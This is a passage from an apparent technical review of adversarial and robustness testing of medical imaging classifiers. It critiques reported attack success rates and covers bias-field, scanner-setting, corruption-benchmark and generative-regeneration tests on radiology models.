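A simpler explanation is that the networks were already making many of these errors before the attack. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on everyday photographs, with no further training on medical images, and counted any wrong answer after the attack as a success, even if the network would have been wrong anyway. A network that guesses among nine tissue types is wrong 89% of the time without an attack. They report transfer success on CheXpert of 52.8% for convolutional networks and 100% for transformers, a newer design, but without the error rate on clean images, we can't tell how much of either figure is due to the attack. Every chart of attack success by pixel budget should include a budget of zero to show that error rate.

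A stronger attack should also do at least as well as a weaker one under the same limits. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on a network that imitates people judging CT image quality. Physicists can use the network to choose a lower radiation dose. The images show a plastic phantom with cylindrical inserts 3 to 7 mm wide, and the network rates confidence that an insert is present from 0 to 3 and marks its location. A single-step attack bounded by ε changed up to about 75% of the ratings, at budgets between roughly 0.002 and 0.05. The Carlini–Wagner attack changed only 52%, although it has no fixed cap and looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that works.

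An iterative attack with no cap should outperform a single bounded step, so the second figure probably reflects a limit of the search. Balli and colleagues had to convert the network's continuous rating into four artificial class scores before they could run the attack, which may have made the gradients less useful. Their result shows that a CT network can respond to changes too small to see, but this network rates image quality and does not make diagnoses.

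### Early results near 100%

The first studies of radiology models reported almost total failure under attack. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018) trained two large networks on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They merged its 14 disease labels into one, so the networks only had to separate "disease" from "no finding". They then tested ten attacks on 200 X-rays. Accuracy was between 70% and 73% on the unaltered images and fell to 0% or 1% under five white-box gradient attacks, including FGSM and PGD.

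Those attacks had no stated ε. For each film, the software searched for the smallest change that would fool the network, whatever its size. A search with no size limit nearly always succeeds, so the size of the changes would be more informative than the success rate, but the paper gives no distribution of sizes. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues do report that people found the gradient-based changes hard to see, while blurring, noise and reduced contrast were usually obvious.

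Transfer attacks between the two networks were weaker than the white-box attacks, which reversed nearly every answer. Transferred images made with the gradient methods still lowered accuracy to between 43% and 59%. Always answering "no finding" would have scored 53.5% on these films, so these images removed most or all of the networks' useful performance.

Finlayson and colleagues attacked one network that detected pneumothorax on the same NIH films, along with classifiers for skin and retina photographs. According to Ghamizi and colleagues, Finlayson's norm-bounded PGD attack succeeded on 100% of the chest films. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2021) compared chest X-ray models with two, three and four classes. Ghamizi and colleagues report that PGD, again norm-bounded, succeeded more than 99% of the time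 on each model, and that its success rate fell slightly as the number of classes grew.

Ghamizi and colleagues expect the opposite in multi-label models, which they consider easier to attack. The two views may be compatible, because the rules for counting a successful attack differ. If an attack has a 10% chance of flipping each of 18 independent findings, it flips at least one on 85% of films, even though any particular finding usually stays the same.

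Reviews cite one set of figures for images other than chest X-rays. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, quote accuracies of 25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammography and 6.4% for MRI at ε = 0.004. The figures most likely come from Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2022), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, who attacked classifiers of cancerous lesions on those three kinds of scan. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.004 is about one grey level in an 8-bit image. If each model chooses between two answers, guessing would score about 50%, so the 6.4% accuracy means the attack reversed most of the MRI model's answers.

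Each figure comes from a different model, trained on different patients to find a different kind of lesion. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so the figures don't support a ranking of CT, mammography and MRI.

### How the ranking of models changes

Ghamizi and colleagues tested whether the early results were general. The 16 peer-reviewed papers in their review, published from 2018 to 2021, had mostly studied narrow cases. Nine reduced the task to a yes-or-no decision, nine attacked a single network design, and all 16 papers each used a single collection of chest images. Fourteen used potentially strong attacks, such as PGD or Carlini–Wagner, but ran them with few steps and limited budgets. Only two tested a model with a strong defence, and five more used defences that Ghamizi and colleagues call weak or broken.

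Their own experiment tested seven models, each with outputs for 18 diseases, on three public collections: ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and PadChest. Six models used DenseNet-121. Five of these were each trained on a single collection (one of those three, MIMIC or RSNA), and the sixth was trained on the three test collections combined. The seventh model, a ResNet, was also trained on the combined images. For each test, they drew 5,120 X-rays from one collection and ran PGD with ε = 1/255 and 25 steps.

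The table gives the percentage agreement between the correct findings and the one or three findings that each of the six DenseNet models ranked highest under white-box attack.

| Training images | Top 1: NIH films | Top 1: CheXpert films | Top 1: PadChest films | Top 3: NIH films | Top 3: CheXpert films | Top 3: PadChest films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8 | 34.4 | 3.3 | 21.4 | 43.0 | 13.9 |
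| CheXpert | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 9.0 | 19.5 |
| PadChest | 8.3 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 34.9 | 22.7 | 53.6 |
| MIMIC | 8.2 | 5.7 | 17.5 | 27.9 | 40.8 | 49.3 |
| RSNA | 8.1 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 21.2 | 17.0 | 16.4 |
| Combined | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.6 | 32.1 | 19.1 | 37.7 |

By the top-1 measure, the model trained on NIH films ranked first on NIH and CheXpert films but fifth of six on PadChest films. By the top-3 measure, it ranked fourth on NIH films, and the PadChest model ranked first. Models also didn't reliably do best on films from the collection they were trained on.

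Which of the two network designs did better also depended on the measure and the film collection. Among the models trained on the combined images, the DenseNet did better than the ResNet on CheXpert films by the top-1 measure (5.6% against 2.6%) but worse by the top-3 measure (19.1% against 30.9%). On PadChest films, the ResNet did better by both. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that mixing collections makes models less robust, but in their figures the combined model beat the NIH model on NIH films by the top-3 measure.

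In a second experiment, they aimed the attack at diseases that rarely occur with the one the model had predicted, since such a mistake could be more harmful, and they proposed a risk score for these errors. The NIH model's top-1 agreement on NIH films dropped to 2.7%, from 13.8% under the first attack. The RSNA model scored 0% on both the top-1 and top-3 measures, yet it ranked as the most robust of the six by two ordinary error measures, mean squared error and cross-entropy.

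Ghamizi and colleagues take the first experiment as evidence that the earlier claims of 100% success are "far from true" and that some models resist attack. This conclusion is harder to accept because they do not report top-1 or top-3 agreement on clean films, so readers cannot tell how much of the disagreement the attack caused. As the budget grew from 0.5/255 to 4/255, top-3 agreement fell from 34.6% to 13% but top-1 agreement rose, which suggests that the search was too short.

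Their transfer results also suggest that the white-box search was not thorough. They tested the images made on each DenseNet model on the other five. For the CheXpert, RSNA and combined models, images made on any other model lowered top-1 agreement further than the white-box attack did. The combined model's agreement was 4.8% under the white-box attack and between 2.3% and 2.5% on the transferred images. A white-box attacker could have used those transferred images, so a thorough search would do at least as well. The drop from 13.8% to 2.7% suggests the same problem, if both experiments used the same budget.

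So the apparent resistance may come partly from an unfinished search. The changes in ranking may also come from the search, if it got stuck more often on some models than on others. The study still gives good reason to distrust any claim about "chest X-ray models" that rests on one network and one dataset. A repeat that used AutoAttack, adapted for multi-label models, and reported clean scores for every measure would show how much of the variation comes from the models themselves.

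### Are medical images easier to attack?

Many papers repeat the claim, which goes back largely to Ma and colleagues, that medical images are more vulnerable to attack than everyday photographs. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) summarises Ma and colleagues' finding as being that medical images are easier to attack and that the attacks are also easier to detect.

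One explanation, which Gabriel and Yusuf repeat, is that diagnosis depends on fine texture and slight differences in brightness, which small changes can disrupt. Ma and colleagues also suggest that networks designed for large photo collections are bigger than most medical tasks need, and that the extra size makes them unstable. Neither explanation covers every scan, since an enlarged heart, for example, is a large, high-contrast feature.

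*LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence on the question, although its lesion-focused attack was not tested on radiology images. One network outlines the lesion in a photograph of the skin or retina, and a second generates a change that applies only inside the outline. The paper gives the pixel bound ε as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. Li and colleagues justify 0.1 by saying that medical images are easier to attack. This is odd, because easier targets should need a smaller bound, and 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the common budget for photographs.

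On two-class tasks, their attack succeeded on average 89.0% of the time against retinal models and 37.4% against skin models, even though the network designs were the same. A difference that large makes a single rule for all medical images doubtful. Using the method on radiographs would need extra care, since a change of 0.1 confined to a nodule is enough to hide many nodules. Li and colleagues use a standard similarity index to check that the altered image resembles the original, but losing a few dozen faint pixels would hardly change that index.

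Some attacks work less well on X-rays than on photographs. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested a single-pixel attack that had fooled networks on colour photographs, and it failed on all 200 chest X-rays. They suggest that a single grey value gives an attacker less to change than a colour pixel does. Image size could also matter, since one pixel is a much larger share of a small photograph than of a larger X-ray.

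Theory gives no special reason to expect medical classifiers to be weaker than others. Xu and colleagues cite two mathematical arguments that high-dimensional inputs limit the robustness of any classifier, whatever the images show. Undefended photograph classifiers also fail almost completely at ordinary budgets. If both kinds of model fail nearly 100% of the time at 8/255, testing at that budget cannot show which is weaker.

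A fair comparison would use the same network design, image size, number of classes and amount of training data for both kinds of image, and models with similar clean accuracy. The tester would then find the smallest ε that fools each model on each image and compare the distributions of that ε for the two kinds of image. Ma and colleagues' result may well hold for the datasets they used, but the evidence doesn't justify extending it to medical images in general.

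## Testing changes in acquisition, geometry and image quality

An X-ray beam is often slightly stronger on one side of the film than on the other, and a badly calibrated detector can add to the unevenness. This produces a bias field, a smooth variation in brightness across the image. Even a mild bias field can exceed a pixel budget of 8/255, so the baseline attack would miss it. But a formula with a few dozen numbers can describe the field, and an attacker can search over those numbers with the same gradient methods as the baseline.

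### The bias-field attack

Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-Based X-Ray Recognition*, built what they believe was the first such attack on chest X-ray classifiers. They treat the altered film as the clean film X multiplied, pixel by pixel, by a field B:

Xᵃ = X · B

A field value of 1 leaves a pixel unchanged, and 1.2 brightens it by 20%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, log Xᵃ = log X + log B. For a pixel of 0.5 and a field value of 1.2, the logarithms are −0.69 and 0.18, which add up to −0.51, the logarithm of 0.6.

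Standard attacks add something to an image, so they can now search for log B directly. Tian and colleagues tried this and fooled a ResNet50, but each pixel had its own free value and the field looked like noise. To keep the field smooth, they replaced the free values with a polynomial in the pixel's position:

log B(x, y) = Σ aₜₗ · T(x)ᵗ · T(y)ˡ

Here x and y are the pixel's coordinates, t and l are powers that add up to at most 10, and each coefficient aₜₗ sets the strength of one term. T is a thin-plate spline, a warp that works like bending a thin metal sheet. The attack moves a grid of control points, and the spline smoothly shifts the coordinates between them. This warps only the brightness pattern, so the heart and ribs stay in place.

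With powers from 1 to 10, the paper's formula gives 55 coefficients, but the sum as printed has only 45 terms because it omits every term in which x or y appears alone. Taken literally, the sum could not produce a steady change in brightness from left to right without the warp, although that is probably the most ordinary bias field. The warp's 16 by 16 control points add 512 coordinates to the search, still far fewer than the 50,176 pixels in a small film.

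The attack then solves:

maximise L(f(X · B), y) − λ₁‖a‖₁ − λ₂‖θ − θ₀‖₁ over a and θ

The first penalty sums the absolute values of the coefficients. Enlarging a coefficient helps the attack only while the loss rises by more than λ₁ per unit of size, which discourages terms that do little to mislead the classifier. The second penalty sums the distances the control points θ have moved from their original grid θ₀. Larger penalty weights give a gentler field and a weaker attack. Tian and colleagues expect a polynomial with few active terms to be smooth, but one steep term is enough to prevent this. On coordinates from 0 to 1, a ninth power stays below 0.39 for the first nine-tenths of the image and then climbs to 1.

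Neither penalty is a hard limit. The search takes ten steps and moves each coefficient by 0.06 per step, so a coefficient that starts at zero can reach 0.6. On the same coordinates, a single term with that coefficient would brighten the far corner by 82%. The method does not tie the strength of the field to what an X-ray machine produces.

### Lower success but better transfer

Tian and colleagues tested their bias-field attack on 5,863 chest X-rays labelled pneumonia or normal. Their three networks classified between 87.8% and 88.9% of clean X-rays correctly. For comparison, they ran five noise attacks that could change each pixel by at most 0.1, or about 25/255. On ResNet50, four of the five succeeded every time, and FGSM succeeded 67.8% of the time. The bias-field attack succeeded 38.69% of the time.

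| Network used to make the images | White-box success, bias field | Network attacked by transfer | Transfer success, bias field | Transfer success, best noise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 38.69% | MobileNet | 7.57% | 1.08% |
| ResNet50 | 38.69% | DenseNet121 | 14.05% | 0.18% |
| DenseNet121 | 34.49% | ResNet50 | 7.78% | 2.53% |
| DenseNet121 | 34.49% | MobileNet | 5.95% | 1.26% |
| MobileNet | 33.51% | ResNet50 | 20.07% | 0.72% |
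| MobileNet | 33.51% | DenseNet121 | 18.98% | 0.18% |

These rates appear to leave out films that a network misread before the attack, because several noise attacks have a transfer rate of 0% even though each network misread more than 11% of clean films.

Tian and colleagues say that smooth fields transfer better because they exploit weaknesses that networks share, while noise exploits quirks of one network. That may be right, but their noise attacks transferred unusually badly. In experiments by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, noise made on one chest X-ray network removed most of the useful accuracy of another. The attack software that Tian and colleagues used may have stopped at the smallest change that fooled the first network, which would have had little effect on a second. A fair comparison would use noise and fields of matched strength.

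The transfer figures also vary between runs. When Tian and colleagues repeated the main settings in a second experiment, transfer from DenseNet121 to ResNet50 was 14.65%, compared with 7.78% in the first.

In the second experiment, when the researchers removed the lowest powers from the polynomial, the white-box attack's success rate on ResNet50 fell from 38.34% to 18.81%. Much of the harm therefore came from the broadest variations in brightness, which most resemble real unevenness. A finer warp made almost no difference, with success rates between 37.6% and 38.3% for every grid from 4 by 4 to 16 by 16.

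Tian and colleagues also mapped the regions responsible for the errors in 240 attacked films and found them mainly at the top and bottom. They suggest that designers of future networks should take this into account. But the field's high-power terms are largest near the edges of an image, so the field may simply have been strongest there.

The paper reports no results for random smooth fields of the same strength. Without that control, a hospital can't use the 38.69% to estimate how often ordinary unevenness would cause an error.

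The choice of data makes the results harder to interpret. Pneumonia usually shows as a whiter area in the lung, and a smooth bias field can whiten or darken the base of a lung. Some of the normal films that the networks called pneumonia might therefore have looked suspicious to a radiologist too, but the study had no radiologists check them. Its evidence of realism consists of example images and scores from BRISQUE, an automatic measure of image quality on which lower is better. The bias-field images made on ResNet50 scored 28.6, against 30.0 for one of the noise attacks, but a film can score well and still show a different disease. The results may also not carry over to multi-label models, since a field that imitates pneumonia need not imitate a fracture or a collapsed lung.

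### Changing the settings of an ultrasound scanner

An ultrasound scanner builds its picture from raw echoes, using settings that the operator can change. Byra, Styczynski and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks on deep learning models for fatty liver disease classification*, searched over three of these settings. One is the attenuation coefficient β. Deep echoes come back weaker, so the software amplifies them by an amount that grows with β and depth. The other two are a lower threshold, below which the software shows everything as black, and an upper threshold, above which it shows everything as white.

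| Setting | Starting value | Permitted range | Value in one successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuation coefficient β, dB per cm per MHz | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 | 1.05 |
| Lower threshold, dB | 10 | 5 to 15 | 11.5 |
| Upper threshold, dB | 55 | 50 to 60 | 54.5 |

The attack is black-box. Byra and colleagues had no formula for how the loss depends on a scanner setting, so they estimated the slope by nudging each setting up and down by a small amount h:

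∂L/∂β ≈ (L(β + h) − L(β − h)) / 2h

Three settings need six such trials per step. The search then moved each setting by a fixed amount in the harmful direction and stopped when the prediction flipped or the settings reached their limits.

The raw echoes came from 33 patients, and liver biopsies had shown which of them had fatty liver disease. The network classified 27 patients correctly at the starting settings, and the attack changed the prediction for 13 of these (48%). With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 31% to 66%.

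Small changes to the settings in the table changed many pixel values substantially. At the starting thresholds, the image spreads 45 dB over 256 grey levels, or about 5.7 levels per decibel. At 2.5 MHz and a depth of 10 cm, raising β from 0.9 to 1.05 adds 3.75 dB, even if the software corrects only for the echo's one-way journey. That is about 21 grey levels, more than the 8 that a budget of 8/255 allows.

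A more thorough search might have found more failures. In all 14 unsuccessful cases, the search stopped when it reached the limits of the permitted range. A tester could instead try every combination in a full grid with the same step sizes, which has 7,497 combinations per patient.

The labels in this study are unusually reliable because they come from biopsies, which don't depend on the image. Changing the image can still change the visible evidence, however. Fat weakens the ultrasound beam, so one sign of the disease is fading in the deep part of the liver. Raising β counteracts that fading, so a network that then misses the disease may be responding correctly to an image that no longer shows it.

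Byra and colleagues chose limits that kept the changes fairly small, but did not compare those limits with the settings that operators use. Their training data apparently included images from the same 33 patients, all at the starting settings. The 82% accuracy before the attack may therefore be higher than it would be on new patients, and training did little to prepare the network for variation in this scanner's images. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, attacked ultrasound images differently, by strengthening speckle near the edges of thyroid nodules, but the network they tested outlines nodules and does not make a diagnosis.

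### Rotation, shift and patient position

Rotating and shifting a flat image takes only three settings, an angle and two distances. Even with so few, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) found in general computer vision that gradient methods can't reliably find the most harmful rotation or shift. The loss can rise and fall several times as the angle changes, so a search that always climbs may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. A grid search avoids this problem by testing combinations across the whole range. Combining 21 angles with nine horizontal and nine vertical shifts gives 1,701 images per film.

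A rotation test needs a control, because rotating a digital image also blurs it slightly. The blur arises because the new pixels fall between the old ones. The tester can rotate the image by 5 degrees and then back again, which removes the tilt but leaves the blur. If the classifier also fails on this image, the tilt may not be the cause.

Many studies apply random changes and report average performance instead of searching for the worst change. *Machine learning vs. radiomics for discriminating atypical cartilaginous tumors from benign enchondromas* made five altered versions of each MRI scan, with added noise and a random rotation of up to 15 degrees. Average performance did not differ significantly from performance on the original scans (p = 0.90). But if a model misclassifies a scan under 10% of the permitted changes, there is a 59% chance that five random draws will include none of them.

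A small median change in a model's score can also hide inconsistent decisions. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* examined models that classify photographs of skin lesions. Changes in brightness, contrast and orientation moved one model's melanoma score by a median of only 0.014. But in one test set, simple changes like these produced inconsistent decisions for 16 of 101 lesions, because some scores were close to the decision threshold or moved much more than the median.

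The best-known test of this kind in radiology used X-rays of children's hands. In *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*, Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2025) report how a prize-winning model performed on rotated, flipped, inverted, brightened and shrunken images. The model estimates bone age in months, which doctors compare with the child's actual age. According to the trade summary *stress testing deep learning models building resilient radiology models*, 15 of 21 changes significantly increased the average error. The summary adds that the researchers did not quality-check every altered image, so a clinic might have rejected some of them. For example, software can detect an X-ray with black and white reversed before it reaches the model.

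None of these rotations can imitate a patient who has turned to one side. One solution is to rotate the patient's body in a CT scan and calculate the radiograph that each position would give. *Adversarial robustness improvement for X-ray bone segmentation using synthetic data* tests two networks trained on real films this way. Both were most accurate for well-positioned patients and became less accurate as the patient turned further in either direction. These networks outline bones, so the result only suggests what a diagnostic classifier would do.

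Poor positioning is common enough to be worth testing. *Application of multi-scale feature extraction and explainable machine learning* cites a study of 64,315 cases in which most failed at least one quality criterion. It also cites positioning as the leading cause of rejected images, at 46%.

### Radiation dose and everyday variation

Some realistic image changes barely affect performance. *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence* tested 14 chest X-ray models, one for each of seven findings at each of two image sizes, on images altered to look as if they had been taken with less radiation. AUROC changed by less than 0.005 on average and by no more than 0.014. Six of the 28 comparisons were statistically significant, but a large test can detect differences too small to matter. The patient's position affected performance more than the dose did.

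Results can look even better on films that already vary. *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities* reports an overall AUROC of 0.976 for a chest X-ray system tested on 20,000 cases. When the cases were grouped by brightness, contrast, resolution and manufacturer, the AUROC was above 0.950 in every group.

This is good evidence that the system works across a normal mix of films. But the dark and bright films in such a comparison usually come from different patients, so we can't tell from it whether the system would have answered differently if the same patient's film had been darker. The AUROC could also be high even if the system gave all the dark films uniformly lower scores.

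### Photographs of radiographs

Doctors in places without a radiologist sometimes photograph an X-ray on a screen and send it to a colleague. The photograph combines many changes, including tilt, glare, blur, uneven light and the wavy moiré patterns that screens produce. *CheXphoto* (Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2020) provides real smartphone photographs of CheXpert films, along with computer-generated imitations.

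Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *CheXphotogenic*, ran eight of the best models from the CheXpert competition on photographs of 668 X-rays. Average AUROC fell only from 0.871 to 0.856. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which depends on the threshold and equals 1 for perfect answers and 0 for chance, fell from 0.588 to 0.560. Radiologists scored 0.568. Three of the eight models did significantly worse on photographs than the radiologists did.

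Kuo, Tsai and colleagues (2021) found a much bigger loss in *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph*. The average AUROC of a model trained on MIMIC films fell from 0.86 to 0.77 on photographs of films from the same collection, and from 0.75 to 0.67 on photographs of CheXpert films. The competition models were all ensembles of 8 to 32 networks, which may explain part of the difference. The groups also used different phones and screens and tested for different findings.

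More studies should copy an experiment by Kuo and colleagues, in which a doctor photographed the same 202 films with ten combinations of phone and screen. This gives ten real versions of each film to compare, without any simulated damage. The researchers used the intraclass correlation, on which 1 means perfect agreement, to measure how consistent the model's outputs were. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.77, so the choice of phone and screen had a considerable effect. Counting the films that the model classified correctly in all ten photographs would also provide a small worst-case test over real devices.

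### Corruption benchmarks

A corruption benchmark applies a fixed set of degradations to every image, usually at five levels of severity. It is easy to repeat because the corrupted images don't depend on the model. But it tests only a few settings, which aren't chosen for the model being tested, so it may miss the setting at which that model fails.

*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) is a benchmark that applies corruptions to images from 12 medical collections, with the corruptions chosen to suit each kind of image. Chest X-rays and abdominal CT get 13: JPEG compression, pixelation, four kinds of noise, blur, and increases and decreases in brightness, contrast and gamma. Breast ultrasound gets seven, including speckle and motion blur.

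They measure balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that a rare disease counts as much as a common one. They also compare each network's loss of accuracy with that of AlexNet, an old network used as a reference. If a corruption raises a network's error rate from 20% to 30% and AlexNet's from 25% to 45%, the network's relative loss is 10/20, or 50%.

| Network | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, corrupted | Relative loss (AlexNet = 100) | Error under JPEG and pixelation (AlexNet = 100) | Error under noise (AlexNet = 100) |
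|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 166 | 177 | 110 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 148 | 145 | 124 |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 114 | 128 | 87 |
| ViT-B | 78.9% | 72.0% | 60 | 74 | 50 |

ViT-B, a transformer, lost by far the fewest points, while DenseNet121, the usual choice for chest X-rays, lost about 20. These figures are averages over skin photographs, retinal scans and microscope slides as well as radiology images, so the ranking may not hold for radiographs.

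The relative score can make a model look worse than AlexNet even when it lost fewer points. VGG16 lost 14.6 points and AlexNet lost 15.8, but VGG16's relative loss is 114. This can happen because the score averages many ratios, and a corruption that hardly affected AlexNet can produce a very large ratio. The plain accuracies are the better choice for a reader who has to pick one column.

Other benchmarks include corruptions that the imaging machine would not produce or that could erase the evidence for a diagnosis. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) uses MediMeta-C, which applies seven corruptions to images that include chest X-rays and mammograms. One is zoom blur, which happens when a camera lens zooms during an exposure, and an X-ray machine has no such lens. Another is pixelation, which could erase the tiny calcium deposits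 that one of the benchmark's mammography tasks depends on. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) includes cutout, which blanks out part of the image and might remove the lesion.

Choosing corruptions for each kind of medical image seems worthwhile. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested 12 general corruptions and 28 others, each specific to one kind of image, on models that outline structures or answer questions about images. The specific corruptions made up most of the nine that were most damaging for outlining. A benchmark with only the general corruptions would have made those models look safer.

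Testers can estimate the chance of failure under random variation by drawing many settings from a chosen distribution, as Zhang and colleagues did in their probabilistic robustness tests. Tests at fixed severity levels can't provide this estimate. On slides of bowel tissue, ResNet-50 had higher clean accuracy than the smaller ResNet-18 but was more robust only under some changes. It kept the correct label under 72.32% of defocus changes, against 66.03% for ResNet-18. The two were almost equal under motion blur, and ResNet-50 was very slightly worse under changes in colour saturation.

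### Taking the ranges from scanner records

The range of settings tested can determine the result of any of these tests. Gamma correction, for example, raises each pixel value to a power, so gamma values above 1 darken the midtones and values below 1 lighten them. Suppose a classifier reads every film correctly for gamma values between 0.7 and 1.4 and none outside that range. It would never fail in a hospital whose films vary between 0.85 and 1.15, but a test that samples from 0.2 to 5, evenly on a logarithmic scale, would give a failure rate of 78%.

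*Meta-CLIP* (2026) uses a range of 0.85 to 1.15 in a robustness test on CT. *Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications* uses values as extreme as 0.2 and 5.0 on chest films. At 5.0, AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.82, depending on how the software prepared the images. At 0.2, three of the four preparation methods still gave an AUROC above 0.92.

A gamma correction of 5 can erase the finding a classifier is meant to detect. If a nodule has a pixel value of 0.33 and the surrounding lung has a value of 0.30, the correction changes them to 0.0039 and 0.0024. Both round to the same grey level in an 8-bit file, so the nodule disappears. With a gamma of 1.15, it would still be about seven grey levels brighter than the lung. Tests at extreme settings can show where a classifier fails, but those failures shouldn't count towards its error rate in practice.

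Most medical image files have a DICOM header, a block of technical data about the scan. *CheXpert Plus* (2024) lists the fields for one large collection of chest films, including tube voltage, exposure, display window and pixel spacing. Two of the fields are the exposure index, which measures how much radiation reached the detector, and the target for that index. Radiographers compare them with the deviation index:

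deviation index = 10 · log₁₀(exposure index / target exposure index)

If 98% of a hospital's films have a deviation index between −3 and +3, the detector received between about half and double the target dose for those films. Relative noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the dose, so a film at half the target dose has about 1.4 times the usual noise. The tester should therefore add noise up to that level instead of halving the brightness.

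For CT, the tester can work out a range of brightness shifts from the display window. *WindowNet* (2023) cites a typical lung window centred on −600 HU with a width of 1,500 HU. Moving its centre by 100 HU shifts every pixel that is not already black or white by 0.067, or 17/255. The window settings recorded in the archive show whether shifts of that size happen. For chest X-rays, the tester needs the original files, because some public collections have lost the extra grey levels. ChestX-ray14, for example, was released in 8-bit form.

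Settings also tend to vary together. A large patient needs more radiation than a small one, and each manufacturer processes images in its own way. If the tester samples each setting independently, some combinations would never be used on a real machine. It's safer to pick a real film at random and copy all its settings.

An archive can also make the range too narrow, because radiographers usually delete the films they reject. If the classifier will run on the scanner before anyone checks the image, the tester should ask for the rejected films and include their tilts and exposures in the range. If it will run only on accepted films, the archive is the right source.

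The type of change also has to suit the scanner. Meta-CLIP's CT test includes spikes in k-space, the frequency data that an MRI scanner records. These spikes cover an MRI image with stripes, but CT scanners don't record k-space, so their records can't provide a realistic range for the spikes.

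## Testing with images generated from altered prompts and reports

A hospital's scanner records can supply a realistic range for exposure or tilt, but not for generated images. To produce these images, testers edit the text that guides a generative model, either a short prompt or a whole radiology report. They then run the classifier on the results. Published failure rates are high, but the generator also unintentionally changes other parts of the image, so testers need to measure how much of the failure the generator itself causes.

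### How the generator rebuilds a film

Text-guided attacks on radiology classifiers have mostly used Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates images from text. An encoder compresses a 512 by 512 pixel image into a code, a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell. The program adds random noise to the code, and a network called a U-Net uses the text to help estimate that noise. The program subtracts the estimate, and a decoder turns the cleaned code back into an image.

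To draw a new film from text alone, the program starts with pure noise and repeats the denoising many times. To alter an existing film, it adds a limited amount of noise to that film's code, so most of the anatomy survives. With z₀ for the film's code, n for the noise and α for a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the code remains, the noisy code is:

zₜ = √α · z₀ + √(1 − α) · n

If n̂ is the network's estimate of the noise, a single denoising step gives:

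ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − α) · n̂) / √α = z₀ + √((1 − α)/α) · (n − n̂)

A perfect estimate would return the original code. Any error in the estimate enters the film multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise level, which is 0.1 when α is 0.99 and 1 when α is 0.5. The text affects the film only through the estimate n̂, so an attacker who alters the text chooses the errors, and the noise level limits the harm they can do. The estimate contains errors even when the text is harmless.

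Some of these attacks change the numbers that the image generator computes from a prompt, rather than the prompt's words. Stable Diffusion 1.4 converts a prompt into 77 lists of 768 numbers, or 59,136 in all, which is more than the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 film. A gradient search can adjust these numbers freely, so the result may not match any prompt a person could type.

### Regeneration without an attack

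In a regeneration control, researchers pass the film through the same generator without the misleading change and record how the classifier's output shifts. The attack studies did not include this control, but researchers with other aims have made similar measurements.

Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains*, tested only the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion, with no added noise, on 1,000 chest X-rays each from the MIMIC and CheXpert collections. On SSIM, a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images, the rebuilt films scored 0.93 for MIMIC and 0.85 for CheXpert. A radiologist compared 100 rebuilt MIMIC films with the originals and rated the rebuilt films 4.51 out of 5 on average. None scored below 3, the grade for errors that might affect a diagnosis.

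The encoder is designed to discard fine detail, and this loss may matter more for a small lesion than for a pool of fluid. It also scrambled the small printed annotations in the corner of almost every film. A classifier that relied on a hospital's printed marker could therefore change its prediction for a reason unrelated to the lungs.

Some other generators remove signs of disease. In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021), chest X-rays often received lower disease scores after an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, rebuilt them without any deliberate change. *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder* (2024) shows a vertebra that looked much the same overall after one generator rebuilt it, except that the cavity left by the fracture had mostly disappeared.

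Bertrand and Cardei (2026) made the most detailed measurement in *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography*. They cropped lesions from mammograms, rebuilt the crops with two autoencoders and a diffusion model, and ran fixed classifiers on both versions. The classifier that separates benign from malignant masses had an accuracy of 72.7% and an AUROC of 0.802 on the original versions of 271 test crops. The last column of the table follows from the classifier's accuracy and the share of predictions that changed.

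| Generator | SSIM | Change in AUROC | Predictions that changed | Correct predictions that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-GAN autoencoder | 0.988 | −0.005 | 12.5% | 8% |
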